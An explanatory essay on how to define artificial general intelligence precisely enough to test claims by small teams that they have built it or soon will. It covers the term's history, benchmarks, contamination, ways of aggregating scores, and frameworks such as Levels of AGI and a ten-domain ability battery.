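# Defining General Intelligence to Assess Claims of Imminent AGI by Small Teams

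## What small teams claim, and why the definition decides the answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of tasks. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else, as Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum point out in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020). The largest AI companies say they are working towards AGI. So do many individuals and very small firms, and some of them say they are nearly there or have finished. Whether such a claim can be true or false depends on what the speaker means by AGI, and people have meant very different things by it from the beginning.

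### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 paper about arms races. The draft of *Nanotechnology and International Security* describes AI systems that equal the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could do the work, such as running a mine or planning a battle.

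The term in use today began as a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and says that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel said that the name lacked pizazz. He also finds fault with all three of its words: "artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real system is general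 without limit, and outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

The book described AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones its builders had not foreseen. An AI that could manage a factory but had no self-understanding could meet Gubrud's definition but not this one. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

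Companies then adopted the term. Legg put it on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which made the test economic rather than mental. Kahn, citing The Information, reports that a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the range of tasks narrowed from anything a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to anything a person can do at a computer, and then to most of the computer work that somebody would pay for.

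There is also confusion about how good a general system has to be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviews in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's early figures, says that today's machines still do not deserve to be called "general". So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra, informed people could disagree about the claim even if they agreed on all the facts about the model.

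Some critics would drop the term "AGI" altogether. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the research institute AI Now, which calls it "purely a marketing term". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) objects more narrowly that many definitions come from the companies that sell the systems, and that a company's definition tends to reflect the strengths of its latest model. A definition can be good even if the company that wrote it is self-interested, but readers should know who wrote it.

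### Arrival, imminence and the hedge

An *arrival claim* is a statement that an existing system already is AGI. If the speaker has said what AGI requires, a shortfall on any requirement refutes the claim, and anyone with access to the system can look for one now. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made an arrival claim on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's test was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman's test has a clear pass mark, but few researchers would accept that passing it amounts to general intelligence.

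An *imminence claim* is a statement that a named team will build AGI within a few years. Events before the deadline can make the claim improbable but cannot strictly refute it. It becomes false when the deadline passes without the promised system, provided that the speaker gave a deadline and nobody has since changed the meaning of AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". That sounds like an imminence claim, but it gives no date, so no missed deadline can refute it.

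Hedged claims sound like arrival claims but commit the speaker to much less. In December 2025 the Tokyo company Integral AI announced the "first AGI-capable model" and, in the same press release, described it as "still in its infancy". Microsoft researchers similarly called OpenAI's GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of AGI in 2023. As worded, neither statement has a clear way of being wrong, because a passed test counts as evidence of AGI while a failed one can be put down to the system's immaturity. Listeners could turn such a statement into a testable imminence claim by asking what the system will be able to do, after what further work and by when, but they seldom do. After an interview with Integral AI's chief executive, Danaylov (2025) thought it credible that AGI, or at least the groundwork for it, had arrived, but his headline, *Did Integral AI’s Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*,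 mentions only AGI.

### What makes a team small, and how it might get there

"Small" here means small beside the leading laboratories, in people, money and computing power. No particular headcount marks the border.

The best count of AGI projects dates from 2020, before the commercial boom in language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects in 37 countries, including OpenCog. Most were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest. The survey separately counted many other projects that stated a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. It relied on public information, mostly in English, so 72 is a lower bound. As a rough comparison of funding, Kahn writes that OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025 and still burned through $8 billion in cash. A start-up with $10 million in the bank has one eight-hundredth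 of the cash OpenAI burned that year.

Teams need computing power both to build a system and to run it. When OpenAI's o3 model attempted a set of visual puzzles around the start of 2025, each puzzle cost about $30 in an economical setting and about $3,000 in an expensive one, according to Science News. At the higher rate, a hundred puzzles would cost $300,000, more than many small companies could spend on a single test.

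A small team has roughly three routes to AGI, and they call for different evidence.

A small team can train a model from scratch by known methods. Performance under those methods has tended to improve in a regular way as developers add computing power and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this regularity among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. It puts a small team at a disadvantage, because the team would be using the same methods as the leading developers with a fraction of their computing power.

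A small team can also build on someone else's model by renting one from a large laboratory, or downloading one that the developer has released, and writing software around it. This is cheap and can produce impressive results. But other customers can rent the same model, and its maker already has it, so the team has to show what it added before it can take credit for the result.

The remaining route is a new method that needs far less computing power. Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet; it would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn better. If he is right, a lack of money matters little, and a handful of people might overtake everyone. The small teams with the boldest claims tend to say they are taking this route. It is also the hardest to judge from outside, because the record of existing methods is a poor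 guide to a method that nobody else has tried. In practice, teams mix the routes. A company may advertise a new architecture but rely mostly on a rented model, and only testing will reveal this.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet released in 2019, each task shows a few grids of coloured squares changing according to a hidden rule. The system being tested has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

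A *held-out test* is a test whose items the developer has not seen. An examiner might write fifty new puzzles, keep them on her own machine and publish only the score. This guards against *contamination*, in which test items or close copies of them get into the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI's o3 raised this concern, according to Science News. It answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take professional mathematicians hours, but OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark and had access to the test data while developing the model. This access doesn't prove that the problems influenced the result, but an outsider can't rule it out. Sarma and colleagues report documented contamination across widely used tests and say that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years.

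The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. For example, a harness might let a language model search the web and save what it finds. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and harness together because that is what people will use. They admit that a better harness could then make a system count as more intelligent even if the model hasn't changed, which is a little like judging a person more intelligent because someone handed her a calculator.

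An *ablation* removes one part of a system to measure how much the result depended on it. Suppose a start-up credits its success to a new memory module. The examiner removes the module, keeps the rented model and reruns the test. If the score drops from 70 to 69, the module contributed little to the result.

### One short claim

Suppose the founder of a six-person company announces: "Our system will match humans by next year." It sounds like a plain prediction.

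A year later an examiner tests the system. It outperforms 95% of adults at mathematics and factual recall, but 90% of adults outperform it at remembering what somebody told them last week. The founder averages the scores and declares success. A critic declares failure, arguing that AGI has to reach the human median in every major ability, the standard Kahn attributes to the Google DeepMind researchers. A third person says that "humans" obviously meant experts. A fourth points out that an engineer restarted the system eleven times during the test. They all read the scores correctly, but the sentence left out which people, which tasks, how to combine the results and how much help to allow, so no result could have confirmed or refuted it.

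A team could instead claim, "By 31 December next year our system, without human help, will score at or above the median of a representative sample of adults in each of ten named abilities, on tasks that an outside examiner has kept from us." This may be a poor definition of AGI, but everyone will be able to tell if the claim fails.

The verdict on real claims also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it under the main families of definition. The argument could be accepted only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on graded levels of capability, a human-style profile of mental abilities or efficiency in learning new skills. Under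 the economic definitions, there could be no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and says others need to repeat the exercise, so the individual verdicts are provisional, though the spread among them is harder to dismiss. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether AGI is here, near or possible to people using different definitions without saying so.

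Forecasts differ by decades depending on the definition. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Fixing the terms makes it possible to test a claim against events, but it will not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

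### Who has to judge, and what mistakes cost

Funders hear these claims first. A funder who believes a false claim loses the investment and leaves less money for better projects, but one who rejects a true claim misses an enormous return. Because the possible loss is limited and the possible gain is almost unlimited, a funder can reasonably back a team that will probably fail, so an investment is weak evidence that the team's claim is true.

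Officials face a different balance. If they believe a false claim, they may spend money and attention on a nonexistent emergency, or write rules around a product that does not work. If they dismiss a true one, they are unprepared for a powerful system controlled by people they know little about. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified a cluster of small private companies with no visible work on safety, which makes dismissing a true claim more serious, even if that mistake is unlikely in any single case.

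Journalists pass their mistakes on to the public. Most headlines about Huang's remark left out Fridman's definition. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that continued focus on claims of imminent AGI could muddle public understanding of existing technology. Dismissing such claims by reflex is also a mistake. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", and a reporter who kept to that view would have missed many developments since.

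Forecasters have to assign a probability to the claim, but no AGI forecast has yet come due in a way that would show whose probabilities to trust. A loosely worded question makes this worse, because forecasters will argue about the wording when the date arrives. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to tie decisions to observable events, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. Officials can then act without first deciding whether the system is AGI.

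## What a measurable definition has to specify

Two examiners who separately apply a measurable definition to the same system should reach the same verdict. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, asks that a definition be testable on observable behaviour, possible for a system to fail, and applicable to humans and machines alike. "Human-level ability across a wide range of tasks" cannot be tested until somebody settles nine further matters, from the list of tasks to the amount of help allowed. If these are left open until the scores are known, a claimant will naturally choose the version that the system passes, and a sceptic can insist on whatever it failed.

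### Tasks, people and pass marks

The *task scope* is the set of tasks over which a team claims generality, and the weight of each task. The word "general" doesn't specify this scope. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) lists eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by generality, including variety of tasks, the capacity to be trained for any task, and success on tasks absent from the training data. A bookkeeping program that handles two hundred kinds of document performs a variety of tasks but may still be useless outside an office. If nobody wrote down the tasks beforehand, the team can report the ones that went well and call the rest out of scope.

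Stating the exclusions in advance prevents this. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick asks whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs. Readers may think the scope too narrow, but Mollick can't narrow it further without their noticing.

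The *comparator* is the group of people the examiner compares the system with. The median adult, the well-educated adult and the trained expert set very different standards. The median adult probably speaks no Finnish, so a system that translates Finnish contracts better than the median adult may still translate them badly. Ng cites research in which pigeons, after 15 to 30 days of training, classified breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy, which is presumably better than an untrained person would. A founder who has not named the comparator can compare the system with experts where it is strong and with ordinary adults where it is weak. The people's working conditions matter too, since the same person will do better with a search engine and a free afternoon than in an exam hall.

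A measurable definition also needs a *threshold*, or pass mark. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The choice of eight rather than seven is arbitrary, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is itself "an arbitrary point". An arbitrary threshold still works if everyone knows it beforehand. Without one, a founder can see a score of six and call it roughly human.

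When the output is an essay or a picture, the threshold also depends on the judges. Ng counts a system as intelligent with respect to a concept if none of the chosen judges can tell its products from genuine examples beyond a set tolerance. More systems pass if the judges are undemanding or the tolerance is generous. He adds that judges cannot verify work more precisely than their own margin of error allows, so a panel of amateurs cannot certify expert performance.

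### Turning many scores into one verdict

The same scores can rank two systems differently depending on the *aggregation rule*, the rule that turns many scores into one verdict. Suppose an examiner scores two systems from 0 to 100 in ten domains. System A scores 95 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, which is remembering anything from one day to the next. System B scores 80 in all ten. A is ahead on average score, 85.5 to 80, but B is far ahead if the systems are ranked by their lowest score, 80 to 0.

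Each founder would choose the pass mark that only their own system meets. A's founder would require an average of 85, and B's founder would require at least 75 in every domain.

Even people who agree to use averages can reverse the ranking with a modest change in the weights. Equal weighting gives memory 10% of the total. If memory's weight is w and the other domains share the rest, A's average is 95 × (1 − w), which drops below 80 once w exceeds about 15.8%.

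Real systems have profiles like A's. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58 out of 100 on a battery of ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from human intelligence testing, but it scored 0 for storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the result with a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise weak scores. Each is found by raising every score to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

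GPT-5 scored 58 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 and 0 at p = −1. On Fourati's own measure, which averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scored 24 and the older GPT-4 scored 7.

A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero. The score here is 16 because Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth. With one zero among ten domains, a replacement a thousand times larger would roughly double the score to 32, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it to about 8. A founder could exploit this setting as easily as the choice of average, so it too should be set in advance. Fourati also cites in his measure's favour that 24 is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but there is no particular reason why percentages on two unrelated scales should match.

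Using the lowest score also has drawbacks. Fourati points out that it changes only when the weakest domain's score does, so a system could improve from 30 to 90 in nine other domains and show no progress. This is a serious fault in a measure of progress, but less serious in a test of a claim that AGI has arrived, which is meant to find out whether an essential ability is missing. The result also depends on how finely the examiner divides the domains. If an examiner splits memory into six skills and scores each separately, the lowest of the six can't be higher than their average and will usually be below it.

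### The conditions of the test

The *resource budget* covers everything a system may use during the test. Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) divides it into computing power, memory, practice examples, time and calls to outside tools. Human help belongs in it too. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Both scores are genuine, but a claimant who can choose the harness after the test will quote the higher one.

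*Reliability* concerns whether a system has to succeed once or repeatedly. A system that completes a task 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. A founder who posts a video of one success may be showing the best of five attempts or of fifty. The specification therefore has to state how many attempts the system gets and which of them count.

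*Autonomy* is how much the system does without a person directing it. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before the launch because he doubted that it could handle sales and marketing alone. He thought he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week. Whether the system passes may therefore depend on whether the examiner allows those hours or only 20 minutes a month.

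Correcting a model's work is also a way of directing it, though this is easy to overlook. When Mollick asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but detected none of them on its own. A founder who shows only the final version credits the system with improvements that depended on human feedback.

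*Learning during the test* divides researchers more deeply. Ng argues that a language model whose internal settings are frozen, so that it cannot learn, is still intelligent in a domain where it gives correct answers. He treats the ability to cope with new kinds of problem as a separate dimension. Majumdar requires a system to become competent at a task after limited practice, and to perform better on later tasks because of its experience with earlier ones. If the definition does not cover learning, the founder of a frozen system can say that learning was never required, while the founder of a system that learns can let it practise on the test items and call the improvement intelligence. An examiner should decide how much practice to allow, whether the system may keep what it learns between tasks, and whether the human comparators get the same practice.

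Finally, a definition has to specify whether a single system must do everything. Within days of the AGI statements about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. AGI Society argues that having abilities spread across several systems does not mean that any one of them has them all. A small company could similarly add up the achievements of its chatbot, its robot and its theorem prover.

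A bundle of programs can still be a single system. As Musser notes, today's language models can call on other modules for tasks they handle poorly. An examiner can allow for this by giving every task to one fixed configuration, with nobody choosing the component by hand.

### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones grades whole definitions in a similar spirit. His framework, DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI), has five criteria, and he gives a grade of low, partial or high on each. He asks:

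- whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome;
- whether breadth is built in, through a list of domains fixed beforehand or through tasks for which nobody prepared the system;
- whether the definition states a position on autonomy, whichever position that is;
- whether it states the comparator or other standard precisely enough to test;
- whether results stay comparable over time, with any change recorded and applied only to future tests.

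He refuses to add up the grades because a total would hide the disagreements he wants people to see. He graded the main families of definition as follows.

| Family of definition | Testable | Broad | Autonomy stated | Standard stated | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic substitution | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
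| Graded levels of capability | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Human-style ability profile | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Efficiency in learning skills | high | high | partial | high | partial |

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones does not grade definitions on these points, and says that an author's financial interest does not make a definition false.

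The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why the audit matters. For years, money depended on the term "AGI" in that contract. Public reporting indicates that under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI, an interested party, would make the initial decision that AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they amended the deal again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

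Aguilera Briones found the claim that current systems outperform a well-educated adult acceptable only under task-performance definitions, and even then only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which it shares with the ability-profile definition. But the claim omits that definition's requirement that a system match such an adult in every major ability. The systems in his 2024 and 2025 sources did not meet this requirement, because they had severe gaps in memory.

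The task-performance definition also has the worst grades, but they are weaker evidence against the claim than they appear, because they result partly from how Aguilera Briones wrote the definition. No single person or company had put one forward, so he composed it from formulations that recur in the debate, and his version specifies no test battery, comparison group or pass mark. A company could add those details and score much better while still judging by task performance alone. He also composed the claim and did all the scoring alone. When he regrouped the families as a check, the mismatch remained, but he designed the regrouping too, so the grades have not yet been independently tested.

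These weaknesses affect the grades more than the questions, which anyone can ask of a definition without accepting his answers. He also considers the complaint that the stricter definitions demand too much, since a system might do most of an educated adult's paid work and still fail on memory. He does not think the framework refutes this complaint. The complaint is an argument for choosing a different definition, and its supporters should make that argument openly, before the result is known.

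### General over which tasks?

Majumdar makes the more radical argument that a claim of AGI is neither true nor false unless it names a mix of tasks. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T the family of tasks, μ (mu) the probability of drawing each task, Π the measure of performance and B the resource budget. The system must satisfy nine conditions, the most basic of which is breadth. For breadth, it must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching a set performance level on a task drawn at random according to μ, where δ (delta) is the allowed failure rate.

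He proves that the verdict depends on μ by considering a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes if the first task always comes up under μ and fails if the second always does. The system is the same in both cases, so "this system is AGI" cannot be true or false until somebody specifies μ.

An examiner can give System A any average from 0 to 95 by changing how much each domain counts, while System B averages 80 under any weighting. Majumdar also proves that for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any weighting equals its lowest score. Requiring a good average under every possible weighting therefore amounts to applying the lowest-score rule. If a system scores about the same on every task in the agreed list, the weighting hardly affects its average, although the list itself is still a choice.

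This kind of dependence is ordinary. A car's fuel consumption depends on how much of the driving is in town, so testers usually agree on a standard driving cycle. Majumdar's argument that AGI timelines are a category error applies only to forecasts that leave the tasks and the evaluation method unspecified.

Majumdar overstates his case when he says that arbitrarily small changes in the task mix can destroy the property. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5% of tasks and it currently fails 1%. Its failure rate cannot exceed 5% unless more than 4% of the mix changes. Majumdar's proof uses a change larger than the allowed failure rate, and tiny changes can only destroy the property in a system that barely passes. The proof of his robustness theorem has a related flaw, because it counts any chance of failure as a breach even though the condition allows a certain rate of failure.

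Majumdar's best-known conclusion is that AGI is undecidable. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computing theory that no program can examine the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He infers that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible system from its code, including any procedure a system runs on itself.

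If correct, this would rule out a universal certifier, but an examiner could still test one system on a fixed set of tasks. She wouldn't need to read its code or have a method that works for every possible program.

It is also doubtful that Rice's theorem applies. The standard proof relies on programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's systems have a time limit, so every attempt at a task ends. To check breadth over a finite list, an examiner could in principle run every task and count the failures. Over an endless list with known probabilities, she could run enough of the likelier tasks to estimate the success rate to any precision, and could then decide whether the system passes unless its rate is exactly the pass mark. Majumdar does not show that the theorem still applies under these conditions.

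In practice, the examiner would test a sample of tasks. Suppose she draws 59 independently from the agreed mix and the system passes every one. A system with a failure rate of 5% or more would do so less than 5% of the time, so she has good reason to think the true rate is lower. She learns nothing from this about tasks outside the mix, so she and the claimant must agree on the mix first.

### Whether to drop the term

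Some researchers would rather abandon the concept of AGI than keep refining it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, call the concept overloaded and flawed, and question whether humans are general at all. They propose a different goal, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that humans can't. As with AGI, someone still has to specify what counts as important and which humans the system must exceed.

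Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's overriding goal, which is a narrower aim than banning the word. They argue that a shared term gives a false impression of agreement, and that a vague goal makes it easy to interpret almost any experiment afterwards as progress. They also argue that definitions of intelligence contain value judgements about which abilities matter. If they are right, better measurements alone will never settle what AGI is, because people who want different things from machines will keep counting different abilities.

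Even if all of that is true, an examiner can still judge a particular claim. She needs only a *stipulated definition*, which the parties adopt for that purpose without claiming that it captures the word's true meaning. Aguilera Briones traces the practice to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a particular job. Mollick, for example, states his definition in his essay, tries the model on a range of hard projects, and concludes that it is "almost" AGI. Somebody who dislikes the definition can still check whether the conclusion follows from it.

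A stipulated definition can make a claim true but trivial. A founder who defines AGI as software that sorts invoices may be telling the truth, but the claim would not matter. Carnap required a new concept to stay similar to the old one, which for AGI means keeping real breadth and a demanding standard. The verdict should also refer to its definition, as "meets this specification" rather than just "is AGI", because headlines tend to omit the definition. With those precautions, the reply succeeds for single claims. It does little to answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues on the goals of research, although they ask for more specific goals, which a written specification can provide.

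### A specification to fill in

A promise to match the median adult in each of ten named abilities by a set date specifies the comparator, the threshold and the aggregation rule. It doesn't specify cost, repeated attempts, learning or whether one system must have all ten abilities. The example below adds these details, with numbers that are only illustrative.

| Line to fill in | Example |
|---|---|
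| Task scope and weights | Ten named abilities, 60 held-out tasks for each, equal weights within an ability; no physical tasks |
| Comparator | A representative sample of 500 adults doing the same tasks with web search |
| Threshold | The median score of that sample |
| Aggregation rule | The system must reach the threshold in every ability |
| Resource budget | One named harness, web search, one hour and $20 of computing per task |
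| Reliability | Three runs of the whole test; the lowest score in each ability counts |
| Autonomy | No human input after the instructions; a task that needs a restart counts as failed |
| Learning | Five practice tasks per ability for people and system alike; the system may keep notes within a run but not between runs |
| Single system | One configuration, fixed before the test, receives every task |
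| Deadline | 31 December next year |
| Authorship and interests | The company wrote the definition and will use the result to raise money |
| Certification and appeal | An outside examiner sets and scores the tasks; a second examiner hears disputes |
| Revision | Both sides must agree to changes, which apply only to future tests |

Most real claims will leave several parts of the definition unspecified. An examiner can fill these gaps in twice, first with the most lenient choices that a reasonable person would accept as general intelligence and then with the strictest. If the system passes both versions or fails both, the gaps don't affect the verdict. If it passes only the lenient version, the verdict remains unsettled until the claimant fills in the gaps, and those answers should apply only to a test that nobody has run yet.

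## Measures that compare a system with people

A claimant can base a specification on existing measures of general intelligence. Researchers have published several that compare a system with people, using their skills, mental abilities or jobs. Each measure covers only part of the specification. They range from ones that a single person could apply in a few days to one that requires a study only a large organisation could afford.

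### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a grid rather than a single threshold. The rows record performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly limited set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The grid doesn't require physical work or take into account how a system reaches its answers.

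| Level | Performance beside people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
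| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question. An examiner rating a system's English writing ranks it only among people who are literate and fluent in English. This deals with the problem of the Finnish contracts, because someone who speaks no Finnish is excluded from the comparison. The system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were at the Competent level for short essays and simple coding but lower for most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions, and a claim that AGI has arrived would normally have to mean at least that level.

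A claim that cites the grid therefore has to include the level. In 2023, anyone who rebranded a leading chatbot could have accurately said that the product belonged in the AGI column. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreads the grid the other way, describing it as rating current systems Competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level. The confusion is understandable, since the same chatbots appear in two cells, one for the few tasks they did well and one for their performance overall.

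The grid has no list of tasks, no set share of them that a system must pass, and no rule on whether some are compulsory. Morris and colleagues left these out on purpose because they wanted more people to have a say in the benchmark. They would accept a system that passes the majority of the tasks at a given level, but they also expect the required share to be very high. A system that reaches the skilled median on 70 tasks out of 100 would be Competent AGI if a majority is enough, but would fall well short if the required share is very high.

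A system can also be compared with the wrong group of people. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under the paper's own rule, DALL-E 2 should have been compared with people who can draw, which might have lowered its rating.

Nobody has built this test, so a small team can't buy it. The team could write its own task list, but it would need a fresh sample of skilled adults for every skill. Testing 100 people on each of 50 tasks, at $40 a person, would cost $200,000 before anyone had tested the system. Refuting a claim costs much less, because a critic only needs to find a good number of tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

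### The ten-domain battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its task list from the tests that psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this definition testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on a century of research into which test scores correlate. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

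The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total score of 100 means AGI. Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for instance, a system earns up to 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for recalling the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A grader might show the system a grocery list in the morning and ask for the list in the evening.

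| Domain | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
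| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(The 58 that Fourati worked from comes from an earlier version of the scores.)

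GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with very high scores on some abilities and very low scores on others. It gets full marks in mathematics and none for remembering things from one day to the next. The rise from its predecessor's score of 27 to its own 57 was also uneven. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from visual and auditory processing and 2 from the parts of working memory that involve images or mixed media. Two-fifths of the gain therefore came from handling pictures and sound, which its predecessor could not do in the version tested.

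Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total and recommend publishing the whole profile. A system could score 90 with nothing for memory storage, and would then be like a brilliant person with amnesia. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strong ability masks a weak one. For example, a developer can paste a month of notes into a model's context window (the text it can consider at once), and the model will seem to remember them. This gets expensive, and it stops working when the job needs weeks of accumulated experience. A small company that sells "memory" may be selling this, so an examiner should clear the window and test what the system retains.

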